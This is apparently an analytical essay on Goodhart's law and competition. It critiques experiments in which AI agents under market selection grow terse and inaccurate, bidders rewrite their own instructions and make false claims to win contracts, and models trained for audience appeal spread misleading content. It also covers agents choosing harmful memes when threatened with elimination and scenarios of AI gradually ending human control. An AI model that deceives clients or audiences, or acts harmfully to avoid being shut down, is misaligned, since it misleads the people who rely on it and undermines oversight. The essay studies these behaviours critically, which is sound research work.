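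Manheim counts coordination failure among the failures that come from optimizing a measure, and the land auction can be read that way, since winning land is a good proxy for feeding households until the other supplier starts bidding too. This reading does not work for the aquifer, because Manheim traces all the failures on his list to models that do not fully account for how other agents behave, and the aquifer suppliers predict one another perfectly.

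### Whose goal does profit stand for?

Profit is an accurate measure for the suppliers, but the food authority used it as a proxy for well-fed households. If the food supply rises and falls with the suppliers' total profit, that total serves the authority well, because it drops from 80 to 0 as the aquifer deteriorates. But which firms survive depends on how their profits compare. When half the suppliers overdraw, they earn 0.5 and the careful ones earn 0.3, so competition removes the firms that do the least damage. A supplier that earns more by drawing more adds to the food supply below the limit, but above it leaves less food for everyone else.

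The authority therefore sees an extremal failure even though no supplier's measure failed. It can do so because it has its own goal and chose profit as a proxy for it. Without an authority, it is less clear that anyone's proxy would have failed.

On Braganza's account, profit would still stand for a societal goal, because he thinks that maintaining an artificial competition implies one, even if it is hard to define. In an earlier version of the theory, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018), society collects the information that goes into the measure and creates the institutions that use the measure to decide who wins. The proxy in this version is whatever actually determines who survives, so profit can be the proxy in a market even if no official chose it.

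The earlier version also treats the quality of a proxy as a matter of degree. It draws the proxy and the goal as two directions and measures the angle between them. The information that the proxy carries about the goal is

i = cos(angle)

At 60 degrees, i is 0.5, so effort aimed entirely at the proxy does half as much for the goal as the same effort aimed at the goal. At 90 degrees, effort aimed at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90 degrees it does harm. A proxy can therefore diverge from the goal and still be worth using. In the aquifer example, pursuing profit helps feed households up to 80 units and harms them after that.

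Braganza argues that rich economies now serve the proxy too much, because well-being rises with the logarithm of national income while the material footprint of growth, including carbon emissions, rises in proportion to income. Each doubling of income therefore adds about the same amount of well-being but doubles the footprint, which suggests that the harms of growth will eventually outweigh its benefits. But this evidence concerns whole countries and does not show that competition is responsible, since a single planner pursuing national income could produce the same pattern.

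The contrary view, which Braganza acknowledges, is that markets have no purpose. Researchers who model cultural evolution usually leave purpose out, on the plausible assumption that selection operates regardless of any goal. Firms with higher profits survive, but nobody chose profit as a measure of well-being, so it cannot fail as one. On this view, a food shortage is just as bad for households, but it is not a Goodhart effect.

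Braganza's argument is weakest where he infers from the existence of a competition that it has a shared purpose. His own theory describes "lock-in," in which a system persists even though many people recognize the problems it causes. For example, scientists still use the journal impact factor, which ranks journals by how often other papers cite them, despite widespread dissatisfaction with it. If systems can persist through lock-in, a society may maintain a competition without agreeing on what it is for.

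John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) take a position between the two views in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that a claim of proxy failure always depends on who or what is regulating, which agents it regulates and toward what goal, and that no single choice of these is the correct one. A market may behave as if it were pursuing some goal, such as maximizing national income, but that goal need not match what the people in it want. They add that people construct almost all the rules of market selection, so a market's effects are not simply the result of a natural process.

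They also describe a version in which the goals belong to actual people. Each buyer regulates the sellers by choosing among them on price. A household that wants good food for years to come may buy the cheapest food today. That food could easily come from a supplier that is overdrawing the aquifer. The price leaves out most of the damage, so it misleads the household even if the market as a whole has no goal.

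The food authority could charge suppliers 4.95 for every unit beyond 80, which is the part of the cost that falls on other firms. A supplier would then lose 4 on each extra unit, exactly what the group loses. Any charge above 0.95 would stop the overdrawing. John and colleagues describe such taxes as a way to realign prices with the underlying societal goal. On Braganza's account, the charge repairs a faulty measure, while on the contrary view it adds a rule to a process that had no measure to repair. The charge is the same on both views, but Braganza's account makes somebody answerable for setting up the competition without it. That seems fair when a public body awards licenses or contracts by profit, but less fair when nobody designed the market.

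### When competition removes bad measures

Firms also use measures internally, and competition can hurt the firms whose measures go wrong. John and colleagues recount that Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and that some of them apparently tapped the same key repeatedly during their lunch break. A firm that kept paying for useless keystrokes would have higher costs than its rivals.

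John and colleagues describe how such a check can work through several levels of a company, which they call a proxy cascade:

1. Investors and customers decide whether the company survives, largely by its profit.
2. Management wants profit and scores the sales department on revenue.
3. The sales department wants revenue and scores its staff on the number of calls they make.

Suppose the staff make 100 calls a day and 10% lead to a sale. They then cut every call short and make 200, but only 3% lead to a sale. Their score, the number of calls, doubles while sales fall from 10 to 6. The head of sales has a reason to notice, because revenue is falling. If the head of sales hides the problem with an accounting trick, management has a reason to notice, because profit is falling. If nobody acts, the company may go bankrupt. In each case, a measure at a higher level limits how far the measure below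 it can drift.

A single planner lacks this last check. John and colleagues illustrate the difference with what they call an apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory. The factory made millions of flimsy nails when the government scored it on the number of nails, and one enormous nail when the government scored it on weight. In a market, customers would have refused to buy either. Competition among many firms can therefore protect a goal as well as undermine it.

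How well this check protects a goal depends on whose goal it is. John and colleagues state the check for a company whose goal is competitive success in the market. Market selection then acts on almost exactly what the company wants, so it is bound to limit failures of the company's internal measures. The check protects the households in the food example only if market selection acts on something closer to their goal than the internal measure is. In particular, practices that raise the internal measure at the households' expense must also lower profit.

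Suppose each food supplier scores its branch managers on the number of meals they dispatch. A manager could raise the number in several ways:

| Practice | Meals dispatched | Supplier's profit | Households well fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending half-empty boxes, which customers notice | Up | Down | Down |
| Adding a habit-forming sweetener | Up | Up | Down |
| Drawing extra water from the aquifer | Up | Up | Down across the region |

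Competition removes only the suppliers that send half-empty boxes. Firms that adopt the other two practices grow, and their competitors copy them. Something similar may already happen with fast food. Sweetness is the body's proxy for nutritional value, and John and colleagues suggest that companies profit from foods that disrupt such signals. They call this proxy appropriation, because a failure at one level serves a goal at another.

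Competition at the higher level can also keep a bad measure in place. Princeton tried on its own to stop grade inflation, which makes grades less informative about how much students have learned. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the policy. Universities were competing for students, whose preferences were no closer to the goal of informative grades than the grades themselves were.

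The strength of this check in practice is hard to judge. John and colleagues also mention Wells Fargo, an American bank where excessive sales incentives led to fraud, with employees opening accounts for customers without their knowledge. The bank survived. They note that economists have tended to treat the existence of a business practice as evidence that it is optimal, but that a bad practice may exist only because markets have not had time to respond. If any surviving practice can be explained as either optimal or not yet corrected, almost no observation could count against the idea that markets correct bad measures. A better test would compare how long similar firms with good and bad internal measures last. John and colleagues offer examples but no such comparison.

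The check also requires firms to differ. If all 100 suppliers bought the same AI manager and scored it on meals dispatched, they might all start sending half-empty boxes in the same week. Customers would have no better supplier to switch to, and no one could tell from the suppliers' profits which measure was at fault. The 100 suppliers would do no better than the planner in arrangement A with the same AI manager.

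## Experiments on AI agents under competition and selection

The food suppliers are an invented example, and most of the models so far contain no AI. Researchers have recently begun running experiments in which AI agents compete for money, contracts or audiences, and several have reported that competition makes the agents behave worse. How to interpret such a result depends on what did the optimizing. Selection may have changed the population, as some agents failed and others left copies of themselves. An individual agent may also have changed its own behavior, or a trainer may have adjusted the agents from outside.

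### Twenty calculators and a bill for tokens

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated markets of 20 AI agents that answer arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All the agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model reads before each question.

Every agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The two markets charge for different things:

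- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 and length is free.
- In the token market, a wrong answer costs nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) that it writes.

An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers randomly pick one of the five agents with the highest profit per round, and a language model rewrites that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model is given the market's payment rules, and the agents get no feedback and have no memory.

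Repeated rewriting might change the prompts in some direction even without selection. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no money, in which two random agents left each round and random survivors supplied the prompts for their replacements. They ran each condition ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
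|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 843 → 471 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 835 → 1,600 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 816 → 572 |

The last column shows the average number of tokens divided by the share of correct answers. A customer who wanted cheap correct answers would have done worst in the market that charged for tokens.

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An agent with 37% accuracy loses 215 units a round on average in the accuracy market, and an agent using 309 tokens per answer loses 209 in the token market, so either goes bankrupt after about five rounds. To break even, an agent needs 80% accuracy in the accuracy market or at most 100 tokens per answer in the token market. By the last round, agents in the accuracy market earned about 70 units a round, while those in the token market still lost about 60, so selection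 there had probably not finished.

Accuracy and length both rose in the neutral condition, though neither change was statistically significant. Some of the improvement in the accuracy market may therefore have come from the rewriting, which seems to favor more elaborate prompts. The token market moved in the opposite direction. In eight of its ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder, and the surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

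### Which variant the token market shows

Suppose the goal is correct answers, which is what a customer of an arithmetic service would presumably want, and the proxy is profit.

This is not adversarial failure, because the agents did not know the payment rule and so could not exploit it. It also does not pass Garrabrant's test for causal failure, because the problem remains when somebody only selects agents without changing them. Length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selecting the terse agents there would have meant selecting less accurate ones. Extremal failure requires the relationship to change at the extreme, but the correlation was almost the same in the token market, at 0.81.

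Regressional failure fits best. Profit in the token market does not reflect whether answers are correct, so as a measure of correctness, all the differences in profit between agents are error, and this error is larger when an agent skips its working. Selection on profit keeps the error and loses the accuracy that came with longer answers. Biologists call traits like accuracy and length correlated, meaning that selection on one also changes the other.

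But the case only loosely fits the definition of a Goodhart effect. Longer answers were more accurate even without selection, so profit was already a poor measure of accuracy before the market removed any competitors. The same objection applies to Smaldino and McElreath's model of careless laboratories.

A better measure would have prevented the collapse even if agents still had to pay for tokens. In a market that both fined wrong answers and charged for tokens, an agent like the survivors of the accuracy market would lose about 373 units a round, and one like the survivors of the token market would lose about 510. Both would go bankrupt, but the first, more careful agent would usually be among the most profitable and so would leave more copies. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such a market.

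No agent chose to write less. Selection across the population made the answers shorter. But the agents did not compete as shops do, because no agent's answer affected another agent's income. They interacted only when one went bankrupt and another supplied the prompt for its replacement. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. A single developer who tested 20 prompts, dropped the ones that lost money and varied the ones that earned most would carry out the same steps. The experiment shows that a market can produce this failure without anyone intending it, but not that the failure requires a market.

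The study has other limits. The researchers used one model and one kind of task, tuned some settings in a pilot, and switched off the model's extended thinking, so it could work through the sum only in its visible answer. An agent that could reason before answering might depend less on its prompt. Pilgrim and colleagues also expect poor agents to do badly wherever customers check the work.

### A bidder that rewrites its own instructions

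In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an individual agent does the optimizing, with the explicit goal of winning a contract. Two AI bidders compete in each of 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is a junior developer who needs 21 days, and the other is a senior developer who charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet the client's terms, so an accurate bid has to admit a shortcoming.

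The model GPT-4o plays the client and picks a winner from the bidders' statements alone. GPT-4o also acts as an auditor, which sees each bidder's true costs and abilities and counts false claims. After a session, one bidder receives the result, analyzes why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. It does this once, and its rival's instructions stay the same.

Ying and colleagues tested six models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in October 2025. The table gives the results when the instructions only asked the bidder to highlight its strengths and persuade the client, and did not mention deception.

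| Model | Contracts won, before and after rewriting | Sessions with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% |

All six models made false claims more often after rewriting, but in only two to four more sessions out of 50, because nearly every session already contained a false claim. The scenarios, the instruction to persuade and the models' existing habits explain most of the deception.

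Ying and colleagues put more weight on deception density, the share of a bidder's turns that contain a falsehood, which rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. This rise is hard to interpret. Its starting values are the same as in the paper's single-turn sessions, where each bidder speaks once. With one turn per session, the paper's formulas make the share of turns containing a falsehood equal to the share of sessions containing one, but for Qwen3-Max the paper reports 52% of turns and 88% of sessions.

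In the single-turn sessions, the first bidder won about 6% of the time on average and the second about 2%. More than nine sessions in ten therefore seem to have had no winner, even though the client was told to name one of the two bidders. Whatever caused this may account for part of the large gains in contracts won.

As controls, Ying and colleagues gave some bidders advice before those bidders rewrote their instructions. One version told them not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Another encouraged deception and put winning above ethics. These comparisons used only ten scenarios and three models, and the bidders' instructions explicitly allowed deception.

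With the honest advice, Gemini won every session, so deception was not the only way to win. But Gemini and Kimi still averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after rewriting without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret this as rhetorical effort that makes up for honesty, but by their own definition the figure counts false claims. The control did not produce honest bidders, so it does not show how honest bidders would do.

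They also conclude that deceptive strategies transfer better to new tasks. Instructions written after one scenario with the deceptive advice won in all nine of the others for both Gemini and Qwen, while Qwen won 67% with the honest advice, or about three fewer scenarios. As before, all the bidders being compared made false claims.

No condition had a bidder rewrite its instructions without having competed. Such a condition would have served the same purpose as the neutral condition in the arithmetic market, showing whether rewriting by itself increases false claims. There was also no condition in which a bidder faced the client alone.

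The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once a population has adopted it. But the experiment has no such population, since only one of the two bidders adapts, no bidder goes out of business, and nobody copies the winners. A test would put a few honest bidders into a market full of deceptive ones, replace the losers with copies of the winners, and measure whether honesty spreads.

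The failure is adversarial. The client wants a contractor who can deliver and relies on what bidders promise, and a bidder exploits that reliance. This can happen with only one bidder and one client. The rival gives the bidder a stronger reason to exploit the client, but a lone bidder would also have a reason if the client were free to hire nobody.

Whether deception helps an agent also depends on what the other side can check. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of agents write programs that play simple games against each other, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents instructed to deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents. They ran on Kimi K2, which won 90% of its contracts in Ying and colleagues' arena after the deceptive advice. The tasks differ too much for a direct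 comparison, but the client in the arena could not check claims.

### Two drafts from one model

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, and reported that success came with more deception. They began with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them separately for each task:

1. The model writes two messages about the same item: a product, a political candidate or a news story.
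2. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, each choose the message they prefer.
3. The researchers train the model on the majority's choice and discard the other message.

A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

The paper describes this as competition between two agents, but both messages come from the same model, and the loser has no owner, no separate aims and no later chance to respond. A company with no rivals would produce the same training data if it wrote two drafts of every advertisement, showed them to a panel and kept the better one. The trainer is a single optimizer selecting the best of two. The selection is also fairly mild. If the appeal of drafts is normally distributed, the better of two averages only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, even with a panel that never makes a mistake.

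El and Zou measured success by having the simulated audience choose between messages from each trained model and the original model. A gain of 6 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message 56% of the time, not that sales rose by 6%. They used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in the messages. The table shows each run's gain and the percentage of its messages that contained false or misleading content. "Choice" means training on the preferred message alone, and "feedback" means the second method.

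| Task | Model and method | Gain (points) | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, choice | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales | Qwen, feedback | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama, choice | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama, feedback | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen, choice | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, feedback | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama, choice | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
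| Elections | Llama, feedback | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen, choice | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Social media | Qwen, feedback | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama, choice | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Social media | Llama, feedback | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The abstract pairs some figures from different runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the run that gained 6.3 points, and the 14.0% rise came from a run that gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models (Llama and Qwen). Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same run.

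The percentage rises also look larger than they are because the starting rates were so low. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 items, so the 5.7% rise in misrepresentation amounts to one or two extra sales pitches. The 57% rise for Qwen amounts to about five, and it came with almost no gain in appeal, so it was not a side effect of the model getting better at winning. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation was much larger, at about 32 extra posts.

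Llama's social media disinformation fell in both runs, although the audience liked its posts more. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of personal biographies. The gains were similar or larger, and misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. El and Zou acknowledge that these harms depend on the audience. The reported spread comes from running the harm detector three times, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

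Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which is evidence for the gain but does not address the harm. El and Zou note that real users might penalize invented facts, which the simulated audience could not easily recognize because it saw only the messages.

The models were instructed to stay truthful, so truth was part of the goal, but the audience's vote did not measure it. The draft chosen as more appealing therefore sometimes contains an appealing invention, such as a silicone watch case when the product description does not mention silicone. This is regressional failure at the selection step, and training then makes such drafts more common.

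### Holding the optimization constant

The three experiments differ in what changes and in who decides which changes to keep.

| Experiment | What changes | Who or what decides | Independent competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Agents' prompts, at random | Bankruptcy and copying | 20 agents that do not affect one another's income |
| Ying and colleagues | One bidder's instructions | The bidder | Two, one of which adapts |
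| El and Zou | The model itself | The trainer, following the audience's vote | None during training |

None of these experiments varied the number of competitors, and neither did CHASE, in which documents compete for a high ranking from an AI. So they cannot show whether competition makes a failure worse than the same amount of optimization by one decision-maker would.

Testing whether a failure needs many competitors would require changing only the number of independent sellers while keeping the optimization fixed. El and Zou's design could be adapted for this. The audience would always see 12 messages about each product and pick one. In one version of the experiment, a single seller's model would write all 12. In another, two sellers would write six each, and in a third, 12 sellers would write one each. Every seller would start with the same model, train only on its own winning messages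 and be able to read its rivals' winning messages. Because the products, the audience and the number of messages would stay the same, adding sellers would not make selection stricter.

In the first round, all three versions should give the same result, because all the sellers have identical models. If the 12 sellers later produced more misrepresentation than the single seller, the difference would have to come from how the sellers learned and responded to one another.

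"The same amount of optimization" could mean two things here. If the total number of training examples is fixed, each of the 12 sellers gets only about a twelfth of them, and its model changes less. If each seller gets as many examples as the single seller did, total optimization is 12 times as large. An experimenter could run both versions and compare models that have moved equally far from the starting model, measuring the distance with KL divergence as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. The version with more total optimization is probably closer to how real markets work, since each new firm usually brings its own engineers. But in that version competition does its damage by adding optimization, so a single company with a larger budget could do the same damage.

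The threat of closing down may also influence sellers in a market. A complete experiment would include this threat both with and without rivals, because a single owner can threaten to replace an agent.

### Alone under threat, and ten together

Among 2026 studies, *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to this design. Its agents try to earn upvotes by choosing internet memes to post in online communities. Some memes are harmful, such as those with slurs or fabricated claims about public figures. The agents are told that communities may remove harmful posts.

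Sakib and colleagues ran ten models alone, both under ordinary instructions and with a warning that they had to reach a financial target to continue. They also ran all ten together in a tournament in which each agent could see the others' scores. The table shows how often agents chose a harmful meme, for five of the models and on average.

| Model | Alone | Alone, under threat | Ten-agent tournament |
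|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39.1% | 60.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.3% | 57.6% | 21.7% |
| Mistral Large | 37.9% | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.5% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 72.4% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| Average of all ten | 42.9% | 57.8% | 46.3% |

With no competitor present, the threat raised the rate of harmful choices for every model, by about 15 points on average. Nine competitors raised it by about 3 points on average, and four of the ten models chose harmful memes less often in the tournament than alone. Sakib and colleagues attribute the harmful choices under threat mainly to the rule that eliminates agents, rather than to the reward or the threatening language. If they are right, a single owner can produce much of the effect that people attribute to competition.

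The tournament also changed the payoffs, which confounds the comparison. Agents earned less when several posted in the same community, which gave them a reason to spread out. The tournament also mixed ten different models, so each model competed against other models.

In this simulation, Sakib and colleagues set the rewards and the removal rate so that a harmful meme earned less on average than a good harmless one. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more without their harmful choices, and agents that chose fewer harmful memes tended to finish higher. If the tournament had replaced its losers with copies of its winners, as the arithmetic market did, harmful choices would probably have become rarer. In the token market, the same kind of selection lowered accuracy. The direction of selection depends on the payment rule, so neither result shows what a real market would do.

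*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which typically four AI agents each run a vending-machine business for a year, serve the same customers and can email one another. Across 20 runs with 13 models, the researchers classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, although no instruction encouraged deception. They also compared the same models' profits, but not their misalignment, when running alone and in competition.

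They found that an agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, a pattern that an agent without rivals could not show. The association held when they compared each agent only with itself, but it does not prove that one email caused the next. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, and misaligned emails became less common as the year went on.

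The same simulation has rounds in which agents form competing teams, which Li and colleagues leave for future work. Four agents could compete individually in one set of runs and as two teams of two in another, with the same models and customers. That would change the number of competitors while keeping the number of agents fixed. The comparison would still measure only how agents behave during a run, because nobody retrains them or replaces the losers with copies of the winners.

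## Whether the type of failure decides between misalignment and structural risk

Misalignment and structural risk call for different remedies, so it matters which of them caused a catastrophe. The variant of Goodhart's law at work is a poor guide to this, and two other questions are more useful.

### Three ways to classify the risks

Analysts used to divide the risks of AI mainly into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, to consider how a technology changes the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions. One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War. The railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables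 forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which on one contested reading helped to cause the war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. A more cautious engineer might prevent an accident, and taking a tool away from a malicious user might prevent misuse. In the structural cases, the risk would "basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior".

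Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to prevent severe harm. They group risks by the kind of mitigation that would work:

- In misuse, a user tells the AI system to do something harmful that its developer does not want.
- In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
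- In a mistake, the AI system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems. Nobody could have prevented the harm "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

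Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover learned biases and cases where training has convinced a model that a harmful action is good. They also say the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. They leave structural risks out of their plan because these often require new norms or institutions, which are much harder for an AI developer to supply. Whether a failure is classed as misalignment or structural risk therefore affects who is expected to act.

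Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify society-wide harms by accountability, asking "whose actions lead to the risk, are the actors unified, and are they deliberate?" Their questions lead to six types:

1. Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology.
2. Bigger than expected: the creators did not expect a major impact on society.
3. Worse than expected: the creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk.
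4. Willful indifference: the creators foresaw harm as a side effect of a goal such as profit and went ahead.
5. Criminal weaponization: creators who do not act for a state intend the harm.
6. State weaponization: creators who act for a state intend the harm.

None of these schemes refers to measures or proxies. Suppose a single planner drains an aquifer whose limit nobody knew. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this an accident, Shah and colleagues would call it a mistake, and Critch and Russell would call it a case of a technology turning out worse than expected. All of them could agree that it was an extremal failure.

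### What each variant needs

| Variant | Fewest agents | Can one optimizer cause it? | Can selection alone cause it? | What competition adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | One | Yes | Yes | More attempts, and no step that discounts the winner's luck |
| Extremal | One | Yes | Yes | Small pushes that cross a limit together, and losses for firms that hold back |
| Causal | One | Yes | No, by definition | A reason to find ways to raise the measure, and rivals who copy them |
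| Adversarial | Two | Only if its search produces an agent with a different goal | Yes, if the adversary chooses which options the other agent sees | The closure of firms that refuse to cheat |

The table leaves out the tragedy of the commons, which does need several competitors, because no measure fails there.

### The argument from the variant

Someone who wanted to use the variant as a guide might argue as follows:

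1. Each variant belongs either to a single optimizer or to many competitors.
2. A catastrophe caused by a proxy comes from one identifiable variant.
3. A harm that one optimizer could cause is misalignment, and a harm that needs many competitors is structural.
4. The variant therefore shows whether the catastrophe is misalignment or structural risk.

If the type of failure showed whether a case was misalignment or structural risk, an investigator could examine the broken measure and skip the harder job of reconstructing everyone's motives and the state of the market.

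The table contradicts the claim that each variant belongs to one side. If a variant "belongs to many" only when it cannot occur without many competitors, then no variant does, and every proxy failure would count as misalignment. That would include the case where 100 suppliers each draw a harmless amount of water and together drain the aquifer. If a variant "belongs to many" whenever competition can cause it, then every variant belongs to both sides, and the type of failure cannot decide between misalignment and structural risk.

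Finer types of failure can match the number of agents, but an investigator can identify them only after finding out how many agents were involved. Manheim's group overoptimization, in which small pushes by several agents add up past a threshold, needs several agents by definition. To tell it from ordinary extremal failure, an investigator must already have found that several agents pushed on the measure and that none of them pushed too far alone.

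It is also often unclear whether a catastrophe comes from only one variant. The variants often occur together, and different ones can cause the same visible harm. Difficult cancellation, for example, was a causal failure when a manager introduced it and probably an extremal failure when the market selected for it.

For contained failures, an investigator can look for the one repair that would have prevented the harm and blame the variant that the repair addresses. If a supplier invented its profits and an audit would have caught it, the failure was adversarial. But large disasters usually require several things to go wrong, so any one of several repairs would have prevented the harm, and this method can't identify a single variant to blame.

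Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe such a case, a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Switching off the brake was a causal failure if smooth driving was their proxy for a good car, and an adversarial one if they were trying to mislead the chief executive. A working brake, a better test of progress or a unit at less risk of closure might have prevented the death.

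A failure with a single optimizer isn't always misalignment, nor is a failure with many always structural risk. Suppose one owner holds all the food suppliers, wants only profit, and has an AI manager that pursues it faithfully. The manager's pumping turns the wells in a neighboring region salty, and the owner does not care. The AI is the only optimizer, but it does what its owner intends, so this isn't misalignment. Critch and Russell would call it willful indifference.

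Suppose 100 competing suppliers buy the same AI manager and it deceives all their owners. Correcting one firm's copy would leave the other 99 unchanged, so the harm looks structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether changing one system is enough to prevent it. But the company that made the manager could stop the harm everywhere by retraining it. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the copies count as one system or 100.

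The best argument for using the type of failure to decide between misalignment and structural risk is practical. If one actor can cause a harm, one actor can usually stop it, so the remedy is to correct that actor. This is sensible when one actor did cause the harm, but the argument also covers harms that one actor could have caused but many actors caused together. For example, a single planner could make an aquifer fail by drawing 100 units when its limit is 80, but 100 firms drawing one unit each could do the same. Persuading one firm to stop would only reduce the total to 99.

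The type of failure still helps in choosing how to repair a measure, though it doesn't show who has to repair it. Regressional failure calls for discounting high scores, extremal failure for limiting optimization, causal failure for testing interventions before relying on them, and adversarial failure for auditing.

### Three scenarios

Three well-known accounts of how AI might gradually end human control illustrate the difficulty.

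In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like*. Its first part, "You get what you measure", contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping people live well. Christiano expects AI systems to get much better at pursuing whatever people can measure, because they can search through enormous numbers of strategies. At first the measure and the goal improve together. Later, police systems reduce complaints by suppressing them, companies profit by manipulating customers, and advisers convince investors that their money is doing good. People gradually lose the ability to notice and correct this, and a state that slows down falls behind the others.

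Christiano's scenario includes at least three variants of Goodhart's law. The measure works at first but fails under more pressure, which is extremal failure. Suppressing complaints changes the measure directly, which is causal failure, and deceiving investors is adversarial failure. Most of the harm does not need competition, since a single government without rivals could also end up with a police system that hides crime. Christiano presents the scenario as what might happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators want.

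Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a hypothetical "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 forum post. Competing firms sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and it soon replaces the managers. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with one another because they negotiate faster, and eventually they can operate without outside input. For a while they sell people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people realize the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

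Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate to keep up. All of them end the same way, so he calls competitive pressure a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach its result whichever agents carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where people take turns leading and anyone who gets distracted catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one member to leave it.

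The production web looks like extremal failure. In Critch and Russell's version, each company pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, learned by imitating human business leaders. Pursuing these things mostly serves people as long as people are the customers and suppliers, but that relationship changes once the companies can supply one another. A single optimizer can cause extremal failure, so classifying by variant would make the production web a case of misalignment. Critch and Russell, however, make it their main example of diffusion of responsibility.

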